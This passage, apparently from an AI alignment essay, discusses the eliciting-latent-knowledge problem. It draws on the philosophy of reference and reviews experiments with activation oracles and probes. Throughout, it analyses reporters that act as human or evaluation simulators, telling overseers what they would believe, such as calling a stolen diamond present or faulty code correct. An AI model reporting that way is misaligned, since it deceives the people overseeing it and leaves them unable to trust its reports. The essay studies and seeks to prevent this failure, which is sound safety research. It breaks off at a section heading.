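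Putnam used the same theorem in one version of his argument against realism. As van Fraassen quotes it, Putnam imagines a consistent ideal theory that includes the true claim that there are infinitely many things. The theory then has a model with as many objects as the world. Putnam pairs the model's objects with the pieces of the world and uses the pairing to interpret the theory's words so that the theory is true. Unlike the permutation argument, this one doesn't start from the ordinary interpretation. If the theory is false on the ordinary interpretation, at least one of its sentences has a different truth value on the new one.

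Lewis considers the completeness theorem a footnote to Putnam's argument. He says the argument needs only the fairly trivial point that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The exceptions are inconsistent theories and worlds with too few things. The second exception could matter for a reporter because a network has finitely many parameters. If the teachers' answers implied that there are infinitely many points on a line, no dictionary that mapped words only to parameters could make them all true.

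The theorem also doesn't show that training could find the interpretation whose existence it guarantees. Van Fraassen compares the problem to drawing lines of latitude and longitude on a perfectly uniform sphere. Many functions assign coordinates to its points, but nobody can specify one of them, because no point stands out as the north pole. This is less of an obstacle in the vault, where the objects are easy to tell apart and the Gödelizer needs to satisfy only one sentence at a time.

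The owner has a more basic reason not to be reassured. Van Fraassen points out that a theory can be true on some interpretation and still be false. If every interpretation that makes it true takes "cat" to refer to something other than cats, the theory is false as we understand it. Likewise, the Gödelizer's report about the diamond is false in the owner's language, even though it is true on an interpretation she doesn't use.

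### The same failure when reference is settled

Human simulators would still be a problem even if someone settled what the reporter's words refer to. The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues show this, because in their model the developers and the AI system share a language in which every question refers to the right variable. An answer gives the value of that variable, which might be whether a piece of code is correct.

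They define an answer as honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable, given what it observes. A system that assigns a 60% probability to the diamond being in the vault would honestly answer "yes", even if the diamond turned out to be gone. They give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but untrue. They also prove that, under certain conditions, honest answers are always true if the system is capable enough and its observations determine the right answer.

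One example from Friedl and colleagues is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The developers then want the system to judge code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. The system might have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict the engineer's verdict. Both policies get a perfect score in training but give different answers about the subtle faults. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator, which is their more general version of a human simulator.

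Their Theorem 5.1 covers training in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth. They conclude that every system that performs optimally in such training is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer approves a certain kind of faulty code 90% of the time, and the system earns one point for each match with his verdict. The system would average 0.1 points for honestly calling the code faulty and 0.9 for calling it correct. Random slips are less harmful. If the engineer instead pressed the wrong button at random 10% of the time, the honest answer would still earn 0.9 on average.

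By Theorem 5.2, training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes, as in the code example, may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. The same behaviour is optimal for both goals throughout training, but not where the evaluator would be wrong.

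The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Given this assumption, it is enough to show that the honest system and the simulator are both optimal. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would produce the simulator, and it doesn't cover a method that somehow favours the honest system.

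Friedl and colleagues show that the human simulator problem isn't a problem about reference. They stipulate in their model that the simulator's word "correct" refers to correctness, and the simulator still approves faulty code.

Someone could drop the stipulation and say that the simulator is honest in its own language, where "correct" means "something the engineer would approve". This description doesn't change any of its answers. The developers would still release faulty code, whether we say that the simulator misreports the code or that it speaks a language they have misunderstood.

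### Grue and quus

Philosophers have long known that a finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule. Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. But if the remaining emeralds are green, they aren't grue.

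The last reporter in the table uses "in the vault" in this way, and the meaning changes on the sixth night. A human simulator's usage also changes meaning, but the change depends on whether people can check the situation. In its usage, "The diamond is in the vault" is true if the diamond is in the vault when people can check, and true if the diamond appears to be there when they can't.

Whether a grue-like word causes mistakes depends on how the other words are interpreted. Suppose a green emerald and a blue sapphire are the only things nobody examined before the date. If "green" means grue, it is true of the sapphire but not of the emerald. "The emerald is green" is then false, provided "the emerald" still refers to the emerald. But if the two names swap referents and all the other predicates change to match, the sentence is true again. This is a full permutation that swaps the two stones,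 and "green" has the same extension that caused the mistake before.

In Saul Kripke's "quus" example, someone has never added a number as large as 57. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are less than 57, and otherwise it is 5. "Plus" and "quus" agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person shows that he meant plus rather than quus all along.

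A permutation can imitate quus in this case without causing a wrong answer. If the numerals "5" and "125" exchange referents and "plus" changes to match, then "plus" takes 68 and 57 to the number 5, just as quus does. But "125" now names the number 5, so "68 plus 57 is 125" remains true. A pupil with these permuted words would pass every arithmetic test, while a pupil who meant quus and kept the ordinary numerals would fail as soon as a teacher asked for a sum involving 57.

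### Which data and which theory

In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams separates two questions an interpreter must answer. The first, the "which data?" question, is which truth conditions the evidence assigns to whole sentences. The second, the "which theory?" question, is which account of the individual words to choose given those truth conditions.

For a full permutation, the owner only needs to know when "The diamond is in the vault" is true. If that is settled, the competing accounts of "diamond" make no difference to her. But training on five nights doesn't settle whether the reporter's sentence is true when the diamond only appears to be in the vault. She needs an answer to that, because it determines whether she loses the diamond.

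Williams uses the distinction when he compares permutations with a problem that John Foster raised for Davidson's theory of meaning. We could take "London is burning" to be true if and only if London is burning and Fermat's last theorem holds. The addition seems to change what the sentence means, but it can't change the sentence's truth value, because Fermat's last theorem is true in every situation.

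One response to Foster is to require a theory's axioms to lead directly to the intended truth conditions, which would also exclude the theory about Asa's best friend. But both problems return if the evidence doesn't determine whether the intended truth condition is "London is burning" or one of the odd equivalents. Williams concludes that they are a single problem. He compares only equivalent truth conditions, so his "which data?" question is less urgent than the owner's.

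A small change to Foster's example makes it dangerous. Suppose the reporter uses "is in the vault" to mean "is in the vault and Fermat's last theorem holds". Every answer is still correct, and no word's extension has changed. Now suppose the reporter uses the phrase to mean "is in the vault and the power is on". If the power was on throughout training, all its training answers were correct. When a storm cuts the power, it says the diamond isn't in the vault, although the diamond hasn't moved.

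The owner needs a way to rule out the interpretation that mentions the power, and the training answers can't provide one. She doesn't need a way to choose between the ordinary interpretation and either a full permutation or the interpretation that mentions Fermat.

### Whether simplicity selects the right answers

A natural suggestion is to penalise complicated reporters. This should exclude most of the fifteen wrong patterns, because a reporter that changes the meaning of "in the vault" on the sixth night needs extra machinery to detect that night and reverse its answers.

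A penalty on complexity should also discourage Gödelizers, because constructing an interpretation takes extra steps. But if training removes only those steps, the result is an ordinary human simulator, which is simpler but gives the owner the same wrong answers.

It is harder to say whether a penalty on complexity would favour a direct translator over a human simulator. Suppose a direct translator needs 5,000 lines of code to convert the predictor's model into human terms, and a human simulator needs 8,000 lines to model how a person reasons about video. The penalty then favours the direct translator. With a more alien predictor, the conversion might take 20,000 lines, and the penalty would favour the human simulator. If the predictor already contains a good model of people, a simulator that reuses it might need only a few hundred lines to read off what they believe. The penalty could therefore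 select the wrong reporter when the predictor is most capable.

Goodman's example raises another difficulty, because what counts as simple depends on the language we start from. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and was examined before the date, or if it is green and was not. "Grue" looks complicated when we define it in terms of green and blue. But someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen. Counting a network's parameters gives a definite measure of simplicity, but that measure depends on what is easy to compute from the predictor's state, which may not be what the owner wants to know.

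Theorem 5.2 doesn't cover training with a simplicity penalty, because the penalty ranks some perfectly scoring systems above others. This makes an honest reporter possible without making one likely. If the teachers also make learnable mistakes, the direct translator loses points by disagreeing with them, and it has to be simple enough to make up for that loss.

The forum post proposes training the reporter on different evidence, the judgments of experts who study the network's inner workings and can say what a particular part of it represents. These experts would follow each term from its first appearance in the predictor's training. Their feedback would cover the dictionary as well as the answers, so it could distinguish a reporter that looks up the diamond from one that looks up the owner's beliefs. The post acknowledges that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors, and that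 the methods they would need are far from ready.

### Natural properties

Lewis thinks some interpretations are better than others because of the things they assign to words. Most collections of things are miscellaneous. His example of a miscellaneous object combines the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few collections reflect real similarities in nature, which makes them more eligible to be what words refer to. Lewis credits the basic proposal to G. H. Merrill but treats eligibility as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, green things are less eligible than either, and grue things are less eligible still.

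According to Lewis, the most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions connecting another property to physics, the less eligible that property is. The correct interpretation best balances giving words eligible referents with making the speaker's overall theory true.

This seems to favour the direct translator's usage. A diamond is a crystal of carbon, so a fairly short definition connects diamonds to physics. "Something that a person watching the video would take for a diamond" needs a much longer definition that covers cameras and human psychology. But many of the owner's questions are about things like whether something is safe or belongs to her, and those have no short physical definition either.

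Lewis's constraint is also better at excluding dangerous interpretations than harmless ones. It counts strongly against grue, but he thinks undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. The constraint therefore does little to settle what "rabbit" refers to. The owner can accept this, provided that the rest of the language changes to match and every sentence keeps its truth value.

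Van Fraassen denies that we need natural classes to understand our own language. An interpretation of our own words is wrong if it doesn't assign cats to "cat", and we can say so because we already use the word. He accepts that this reply doesn't help anthropologists who have only recordings of a foreign language. The owner can use this reply to explain what her question means, but not to find out which rule the reporter learned from a limited set of answers.

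She can't learn that from Lewis's theory either, because it is a theory of what words refer to, and nothing makes a training algorithm conform to it. Suppose he is right, and the human simulator's word "diamond" refers to diamonds because they are the most eligible candidate. The simulator will still answer on the seventh night that the diamond is in the vault, although his theory would make that answer plainly false.

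## When a human word has no settled application in a new situation

In every example so far, the owner's question had a correct answer in her own language, and the only doubt was whether the reporter would give it. Other questions have no settled answer, because past use of a word doesn't determine whether it applies to something new. Even a reporter that understood the owner's English perfectly would have to choose what to say.

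### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson imagined such a case in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982). An isolated people, the Druids, live on an island where the only flying things are birds, until a bomber arrives. If the Druids first see it in the air, they call it a bird. If they first find it on the ground, with its former occupants sheltering in it, they call it a great silver house and later say that some houses fly. *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* points out that both ways of talking are consistent with how the Druids used "bird" before.

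Before the bomber came, "bird" had two *candidate extensions*, meaning sets of things it could have been true of, given everything the Druids had said. These were the feathered animals and the flying things, and on the island the two sets had the same members.

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) adapts the story to show how the order of events can decide whether a word applies to something new. Edwin, an islander, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. If he first sees planes in the sky, he calls them aves, and when one lands he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees them on the ground, he decides they aren't aves, and when one takes off he concludes that other things can fly too. Either way, he thinks he has always meant the same thing by "ave".

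No permutation turns the set of feathered animals into the set of flying things, because once a plane is flying overhead the second set is larger. The rest of the language stays the same, so "The plane is a bird" is false if "bird" refers to feathered animals and true if it refers to flying things.

Zoology provides a real example. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra native to Kenya, and a few years later they named Chapman's zebra, from what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and blend gradually into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. "Grant's zebra has stripes" is true whether the name refers to the Kenyan animals or the whole species, but "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true of the Kenyan animals and not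 of those in Zimbabwe.

Jackman argues that later usage settles what the earlier word meant, a view known as temporal externalism. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that if Edwin has always understood "ave" the same way, he must have had some stable belief about the word that allowed for events he couldn't foresee.

The owner of a SmartVault can't wait to see how people later use a word, because she has to accept or reject a plan now. Temporal externalism would also give her a new worry, since a plan can affect that later use. Suppose a Druid keeps a prize bird in a SmartVault, and one plan would replace it with a small drone. If the plan also ensured that the islanders first saw drones in flight, they might well start calling drones birds. On Jackman's view, the plan could then make "There is a bird in the vault" true, even though it removed the original bird.

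### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field proposed a way to assign truth values to sentences when a word in them has more than one candidate referent. His example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) was the word "mass" as Newton used it. Relativity has two quantities that Newton could have been referring to. An object's *proper mass* is its mass measured at rest. Its *relativistic mass* is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, and this increases with the object's speed.

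At 250 metres per second, an airliner's proper mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have measured the difference. At 60% of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

According to Field, Newton's word "mass" *partially denoted* both relativistic mass and rest mass. A sentence containing "mass" is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

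| Sentence | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cannonball at rest has more mass than a musket ball at rest | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| An object's mass is the same for every observer | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and an object's mass is the same for every observer | False | False | False |

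The last row joins the two sentences above it. Neither sentence is false by itself, but the combined sentence is, because no single quantity makes both true. So the truth values of the parts don't always determine the truth value of the whole.

Thomas Kuhn used "mass" to support the more radical claim, discussed in *Meaning spaces*, that such terms don't keep the same reference when relativity replaces Newton's theory. Field's account is less disruptive because it allows many of Newton's statements about mass to be true.

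### Answering only where the candidates agree

The reporter could treat the owner's words the same way. It would answer "yes" or "no" when every candidate meaning gives that answer, and otherwise tell her that the answer depends on what she means. Suppose a plane is the only thing in the sky, and a Druid asks the reporter about it.

| Question | "Bird" means feathered animal | "Bird" means flying thing | Reporter's reply |
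|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a bird in the sky? | No | Yes | Depends on "bird" |
| Is there a living bird in the sky? | No | No | No |
| Is the thing in the sky alive? | No | No | No |
| Did it hatch from an egg? | No | No | No |

The Druid loses little by getting a flag instead of an answer, since she can get the facts she needs by asking about eggs. She also learns more from the flag than she would from a probability. If the reporter gave a 50% chance of a bird in the sky, she would think it couldn't see the thing clearly, when it actually has all the information she might want about the plane.

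Adding every fully permuted version of an interpretation to the reporter's list of candidates doesn't cause any extra flags, because the permuted versions give the same answers as the original. But the reporter has to treat each interpretation as a whole. If it combined the names from one with the predicates from another, the result would be a partial permutation, and the reporter would flag questions that have clear answers.

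The rule's main drawback is that someone has to decide what belongs on the list. A candidate must do more than fit past use, because grue-like extensions fit it too. If the list included "feathered animal until tonight, stone from tomorrow on", the reporter would flag tomorrow's questions about ordinary sparrows. Lewis's preference for natural properties would remove that candidate, but it might also remove "flying thing", in which case the reporter would no longer warn that the Druids could reasonably call the plane a bird.

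The list of candidates can also be empty. Jackman describes a speaker who uses one name for a pair of twins, having met each equally often but never both together. Neither twin fits everything the speaker has said. The owner would be in this position if someone had displayed the diamond and its copy on alternate days and she had called both "Alpha". With no candidates, it is trivially true both that every candidate makes the answer "yes" and that every candidate makes it "no". The rule therefore has to require at least one candidate, and in this case the reporter should tell the owner there are two stones.

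Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests restricting scientific terms differently, by selecting those whose supposed referents can be specified within the range of conditions where the theory is empirically accurate. A reporter could similarly use a word only in situations where people had tested it. This would prevent many mistakes, but it might leave the reporter with nothing to say about the unfamiliar plans the owner most needs to ask about.

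### Jade and moonshine

The forum post that described Gödelizers also gives two examples in which a simple "yes" leaves out what matters. In the first, the year is 1763 and the vault holds a lump of jade. A century later, people will discover that what they call jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, which is also what people really need, although they don't know this. The predictor can tell the minerals apart, and it predicts that a plan will chemically turn the lump into nephrite. The owner asks, "Is the lump of jade still in the vault?" The question doesn't seem ambiguous to her, and the reporter answers "yes".

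In the second example, the vault holds a bottle of moonshine, but people at the time don't distinguish moonshine from water, so they call it a bottle of water. A robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. When asked whether a bottle of water is still in the vault, the reporter again says "yes".

| Word | What it might mean | True of the original contents? | True of what is there afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
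| "Jade" | Either mineral | Yes | Yes |
| "Jade" | Jadeite only | Yes | No |
| "Water" | Either liquid | Yes | Yes |
| "Water" | H₂O only | No | Yes |
| "Water" | Moonshine only | Yes | No |

The first "yes" hides the fact that the lump has become a different mineral. The second hides a theft.

The rule about agreement might not catch either case. "Jadeite only" is a candidate if every stone that people had called jade was jadeite. If they had also called nephrite jade, their usage already covers both minerals. The reporter's "yes" is then true, with nothing to flag, even though the owner has lost what she needed. The same goes for "water" if people have used the word for both liquids. In these versions, the word has a settled application but is too coarse for the owner's purposes.

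The post uses the moonshine example to warn against a reporter that automatically adopts the more refined concepts people would eventually develop. Such a reporter would speak a future English that looks like the owner's, and she would misunderstand it. Suppose we change the example so that there is no robber and the moonshine stays where it is. A reporter that uses "water" only for H₂O would tell the owner that there is no bottle of water in the vault, and she would think someone had robbed her.

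She can avoid some of these problems by asking about the object instead of its kind. "Is the bottle that was here yesterday still here?" gets the answer "no" after the swap, whatever "water" means. For the jade, she could ask whether anything has altered the lump since yesterday. But she has to think to ask, and in 1763 she would have no particular reason to suspect that one kind of jade could turn into another.

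### Measuring how much the answer varies

The post proposes a reporter that would warn the owner without being asked. For each possible answer, the reporter works out whether it would be true under each way people might refine their concepts, perhaps giving likelier refinements more weight. It then calculates the variance of the results. If the variance is low, it gives the answer with the highest average. If the variance is high, it gives the best answer in the owner's present vocabulary and warns her that the answer leaves out something she doesn't yet have the concepts to understand.

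If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, and refinements with a total weight of p make an answer true, the variance is p(1 − p). It is greatest, at 0.25, when the weight is evenly split. Suppose the reporter issues a warning when the variance is above 0.1. If it gives a weight of 50% to refinements on which "jade" means only jadeite, it warns the owner about the transformed lump. If it gives them 5%, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and it answers "yes" without a warning.

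This method can help where the agreement rule can't, because it takes into account distinctions that people haven't made yet. It can give a warning about jade even when past usage clearly covers both minerals. It is also less sensitive to eccentric interpretations, since one strange refinement with a tiny weight won't trigger a warning. However, it can fail to give a warning when an unlikely refinement matters a great deal, as in the 5% case. The agreement rule would flag the question if that refinement were on its list at all.

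Both methods need information that is hard to get. The agreement rule needs a list of candidates, and measuring the variance requires a list of refinements, a weight for each and a threshold for warnings. The weights are predictions about which distinctions people will come to care about. According to the post, refining concepts is partly a matter of values, so the owner might not accept the values behind the reporter's predictions.

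The post also raises a concern about how an overseer could use the warnings. As the predictor becomes more capable, more of its answers will come with a warning. An overseer who ignores the warnings is no longer overseeing the system. If she rejects every plan that produces one, the system may protect the vault no better than human experts would.

### Which questions the reporter has to answer

Christiano and colleagues set most of these cases aside. They ask about facts such as whether someone has tampered with the camera, and they describe such facts as straightforward and not "philosophically fraught", since people understand what it means for a camera to show what is really in the room. In an appendix they limit their aim to *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood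 what was happening. It excludes unclear definitions and the teaching of new concepts. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorems also leave out such cases, because they assume a shared language in which each question refers to one definite variable.

Christiano and colleagues think that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people safe in the meantime, people can leave the hard questions to their wiser future selves. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

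The main concern is why things look normal. A person on camera might look well because she is well, because the camera is pointing at a moving picture, or because someone has replaced her with an automaton or an actor. The reporter only has to avoid saying that the ordinary explanation is true when it isn't. It doesn't have to explain how the deception works.

This approach avoids having to settle what some words mean. Suppose an AI system makes a strawberry from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter to say whether it is a strawberry, because it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as one. But the owner can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. The system's strawberry has no such history. The Druid's question about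 the egg works the same way.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame "miasma", a kind of bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. If "miasma" means bad air, there was none, but if it means whatever makes people at the same gathering fall ill together, there was some. The agreement rule would flag the question, but Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. They think the reporter shouldn't call it miasma if a terrorist had instead looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a training method.

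It is less clear whether narrow elicitation covers the jade. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to mention tiny machines in Bob's neurons that made him say "7" when asked for a random number, since people had no explanation for his choice anyway. But if part of his brain had been hollowed out and a machine made him say that Paris is the capital of France, a reporter would be wrong to say that he gave this answer because he learned it in school. The jade seems closer to the second case, because the owner has a false explanation for why the lump looks the same, namely that stones don't change overnight.

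The claim that the vault questions are straightforward is plausible for the thefts people usually imagine, but less secure for plans found by a powerful search. Suppose the owner rejects every plan that would leave no diamond on the pedestal. The search might then find a plan in which a thief replaces the diamond with a laboratory-grown one. If the owner had never heard of such stones, it might be unsettled whether her word "diamond" applied to them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because rejecting the plans that clearly fail makes the remaining bad plans more likely to be borderline.

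She can protect herself by treating a flag as a "no". Locking the door leaves the original diamond on the pedestal, so she loses nothing by rejecting the plan with the laboratory-grown stone. This is why Christiano and colleagues can ignore borderline cases, as long as at least one good plan gets a clear "yes". The post's author doubts that this will remain true as systems become more capable.

Training a reporter to raise flags is a separate problem. In an appendix on errors in the training data, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative. In a borderline case, this would penalise neither a flag nor a simple "yes", so it wouldn't make the reporter more likely to choose the flag. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong. The critic could tell the owner that there are two kinds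 of jade, and she could then decline to label the example or ask a better question.

### Deriving the mapping from physics

In May 2026, a poster on another online forum asked whether someone with unlimited computing power could find the translation by proof instead of learning it from people's answers. Under this proposal, people would first write down the human model of physics in a formal language. Then they would prove that the predictor's model reduces to the human one under normal conditions, as general relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics. Philosophers call this *intertheoretic reduction*. The proof would show which parts of the predictor's model correspond to the things people talk about.

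The author acknowledges that the predictor might use a jumble of detailed and coarse variables, several models of physics at once, or rules of thumb instead of laws. The proposal also assumes unlimited computing power, which puts it outside the original problem, in which Christiano and colleagues ask for a method that needs about as much computation as training the predictor alone.

The proposal's central premise is that two models of physics should have one canonical mapping between them. The author argues that if several mappings were equally good, human physics wouldn't be grounded in anything. Correct answers don't require a premise this strong. Every full permutation turns one good mapping into another, and all of these mappings give the owner the same answers. The four-object vault has 24 such mappings, but this doesn't imply any flaw in her knowledge of where the diamond is.

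The difficulty is that a reduction under normal conditions can leave several rival mappings that give different answers. Newton's "mass" is an example from the kind of physics the proposal cites. At low speeds, relativistic physics reduces to Newtonian physics whether "mass" corresponds to proper mass or to relativistic mass. The proof would succeed with either mapping, but they would give different masses for a particle travelling at 60% of the speed of light. Like agreement in training, agreement under normal conditions doesn't settle what to say about an abnormal case.

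A reduction might even allow a second-hand simulator, which maps "the diamond's position" to wherever the owner believes the diamond is. Her beliefs are true under normal conditions, so the believed positions obey human physics about as well as the real ones. They might obey it better, since she uses human physics to work out where things are. To exclude this mapping, the proof would have to cover situations in which she is wrong, such as the night the thief hacks the camera.

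Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* describes another ideal translation, which uses a single probability distribution over both the predictor's internal computation and the events people ask about. To find out whether the diamond is in the vault, one would calculate the probability that it is, given what the predictor has computed. If the predictor describes the world in unfamiliar terms, the distribution must already include the possibility that the world works that way, and must assign a probability to each event people ask about in that case. Demski concedes that this means solving one translation problem in order to solve another. The Druids would have to decide whether a plane counts as a bird before they could ask whether there is a bird in the sky.

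## What experiments on probes and trained reporters show

Researchers mostly test reporters for language models on questions with settled answers, such as whether a sum is correct, and score the answers against an answer key. A full permutation changes no answers, so no such score can detect it.

The same tests can distinguish two interpretations that agree in training but disagree later, if the tests include questions on which the two disagree and the researchers know the right answers. Researchers usually arrange this by training on some questions they can answer and holding out others for the test.

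### Activation oracles

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Each of these oracles starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will receive. The question contains a placeholder for each activation, and at that position the researchers rescale the activation to the size of the oracle's own internal state and add it to that state.

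The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on quite different tasks. In one, twenty models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. In another, a model was secretly following a coded instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

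A third test used models that had learned invented biographies of a hundred people. The oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and was asked questions such as what that person's favourite food was. Training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% for the open models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low figures may partly reflect weaknesses in the models that learned the biographies, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a "yes" or "no". Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

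These results bear on training agreement but not on reference. They show how far correct answers in training carry over to other questions, but an oracle that gives "tree" when that is the secret word is marked correct whatever its words refer to. The same would be true of the reporter in *Split Personality Training* (2026), which is a second persona inside the model instead of a separate decoder.

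### Same words, different state

An oracle can also get the right answer from the wrong source. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that, which researchers call *text inversion*. A human simulator does something similar when it answers from the video alone.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran a test much like the case of the two SmartVault worlds with identical footage. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. For example, the complete version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete version only its area. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information at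 those points. In a third condition, they gave the model the incomplete problem but inserted the exact phrase it had written for the complete one.

| Problem | Phrase at the point tested | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

The first and third rows have the same words but different problems. The oracle gave the same answer to both in 53 of the 54 cases, so one of its two answers was wrong each time. A reporter that only recovered the text would behave this way. However, the test doesn't show that the activations at those phrases contained any trace of the missing fact. If they didn't, an honest translator couldn't have found it either.

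Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle in which answers a model had given in to a user's stated preference. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the oracle reached 0.60 at best. A simple classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training examples, which probably inflated its score.

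*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the poor results to the oracle's tendency to answer "no". If an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 40% whenever "yes" is correct and 20% whenever it isn't, it ranks every case correctly, so its AUC is 1, but it always answers "no". On one task of this sort, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. This tendency may not explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC. A good ranking also wouldn't help an owner who only hears the answers, unless someone used labelled examples to choose a better threshold for answering "yes".

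Bauer and colleagues then improved the training. They had another model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

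The researchers also asked the same question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On a version of the secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items still got an answer. This method removes unstable guesses but wouldn't remove a stable misinterpretation, because a consistent human simulator would give the same wrong answer ten times.

All this work concerns training agreement. The paired problems are the most useful part for the SmartVault's owner because they directly test whether the answer changes when the hidden state changes but the visible evidence doesn't.

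### From easy questions to hard ones

An earlier experiment tested whether a tool that reads activations learns what is true or what the model is about to say. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". When checking addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68.

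The researchers then trained *probes*, which are simple formulas that turn a model's activations into a score for whether a statement is true. In the key experiment, they trained the probes only on Alice's prompts with the easiest quarter of the questions. In those prompts, the correct answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could do equally well by tracking either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts with the hardest quarter of the questions, where the two answers can differ.

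The probes mostly tracked the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured success against a floor, set by probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts (average AUC 0.53), and a ceiling, set by probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (average AUC 0.87). The best method recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. When training wasn't restricted to easy questions, the best method recovered 89%.

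This is encouraging evidence about training agreement. It is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which shows only that training may produce the wrong reporter. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and it could be harder for a probe to separate the truth from what a careful person would believe. The experiment doesn't bear on reference, because a probe outputs a score for a whole statement, and a score has no names or predicates to permute.

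Later results are less encouraging. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an easy dataset about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on harder tasks alongside several methods that use no labels. Some tasks had a feature more prominent than truth, some had very unequal numbers of true and false examples in training, and some included questions with no right answer. No method did reliably well on all three kinds of task.

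On a set of political claims, most methods detected the claim's political leaning even though the prompt asked whether the claim was true. Given a mix of arithmetic problems and political opinions, many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the arithmetic. One method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

These failures also bear on training agreement, because a method can meet its training objective by following something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues point out that people most need such methods where they have no answer key, and a failure there might go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

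### Wrong labels on single features

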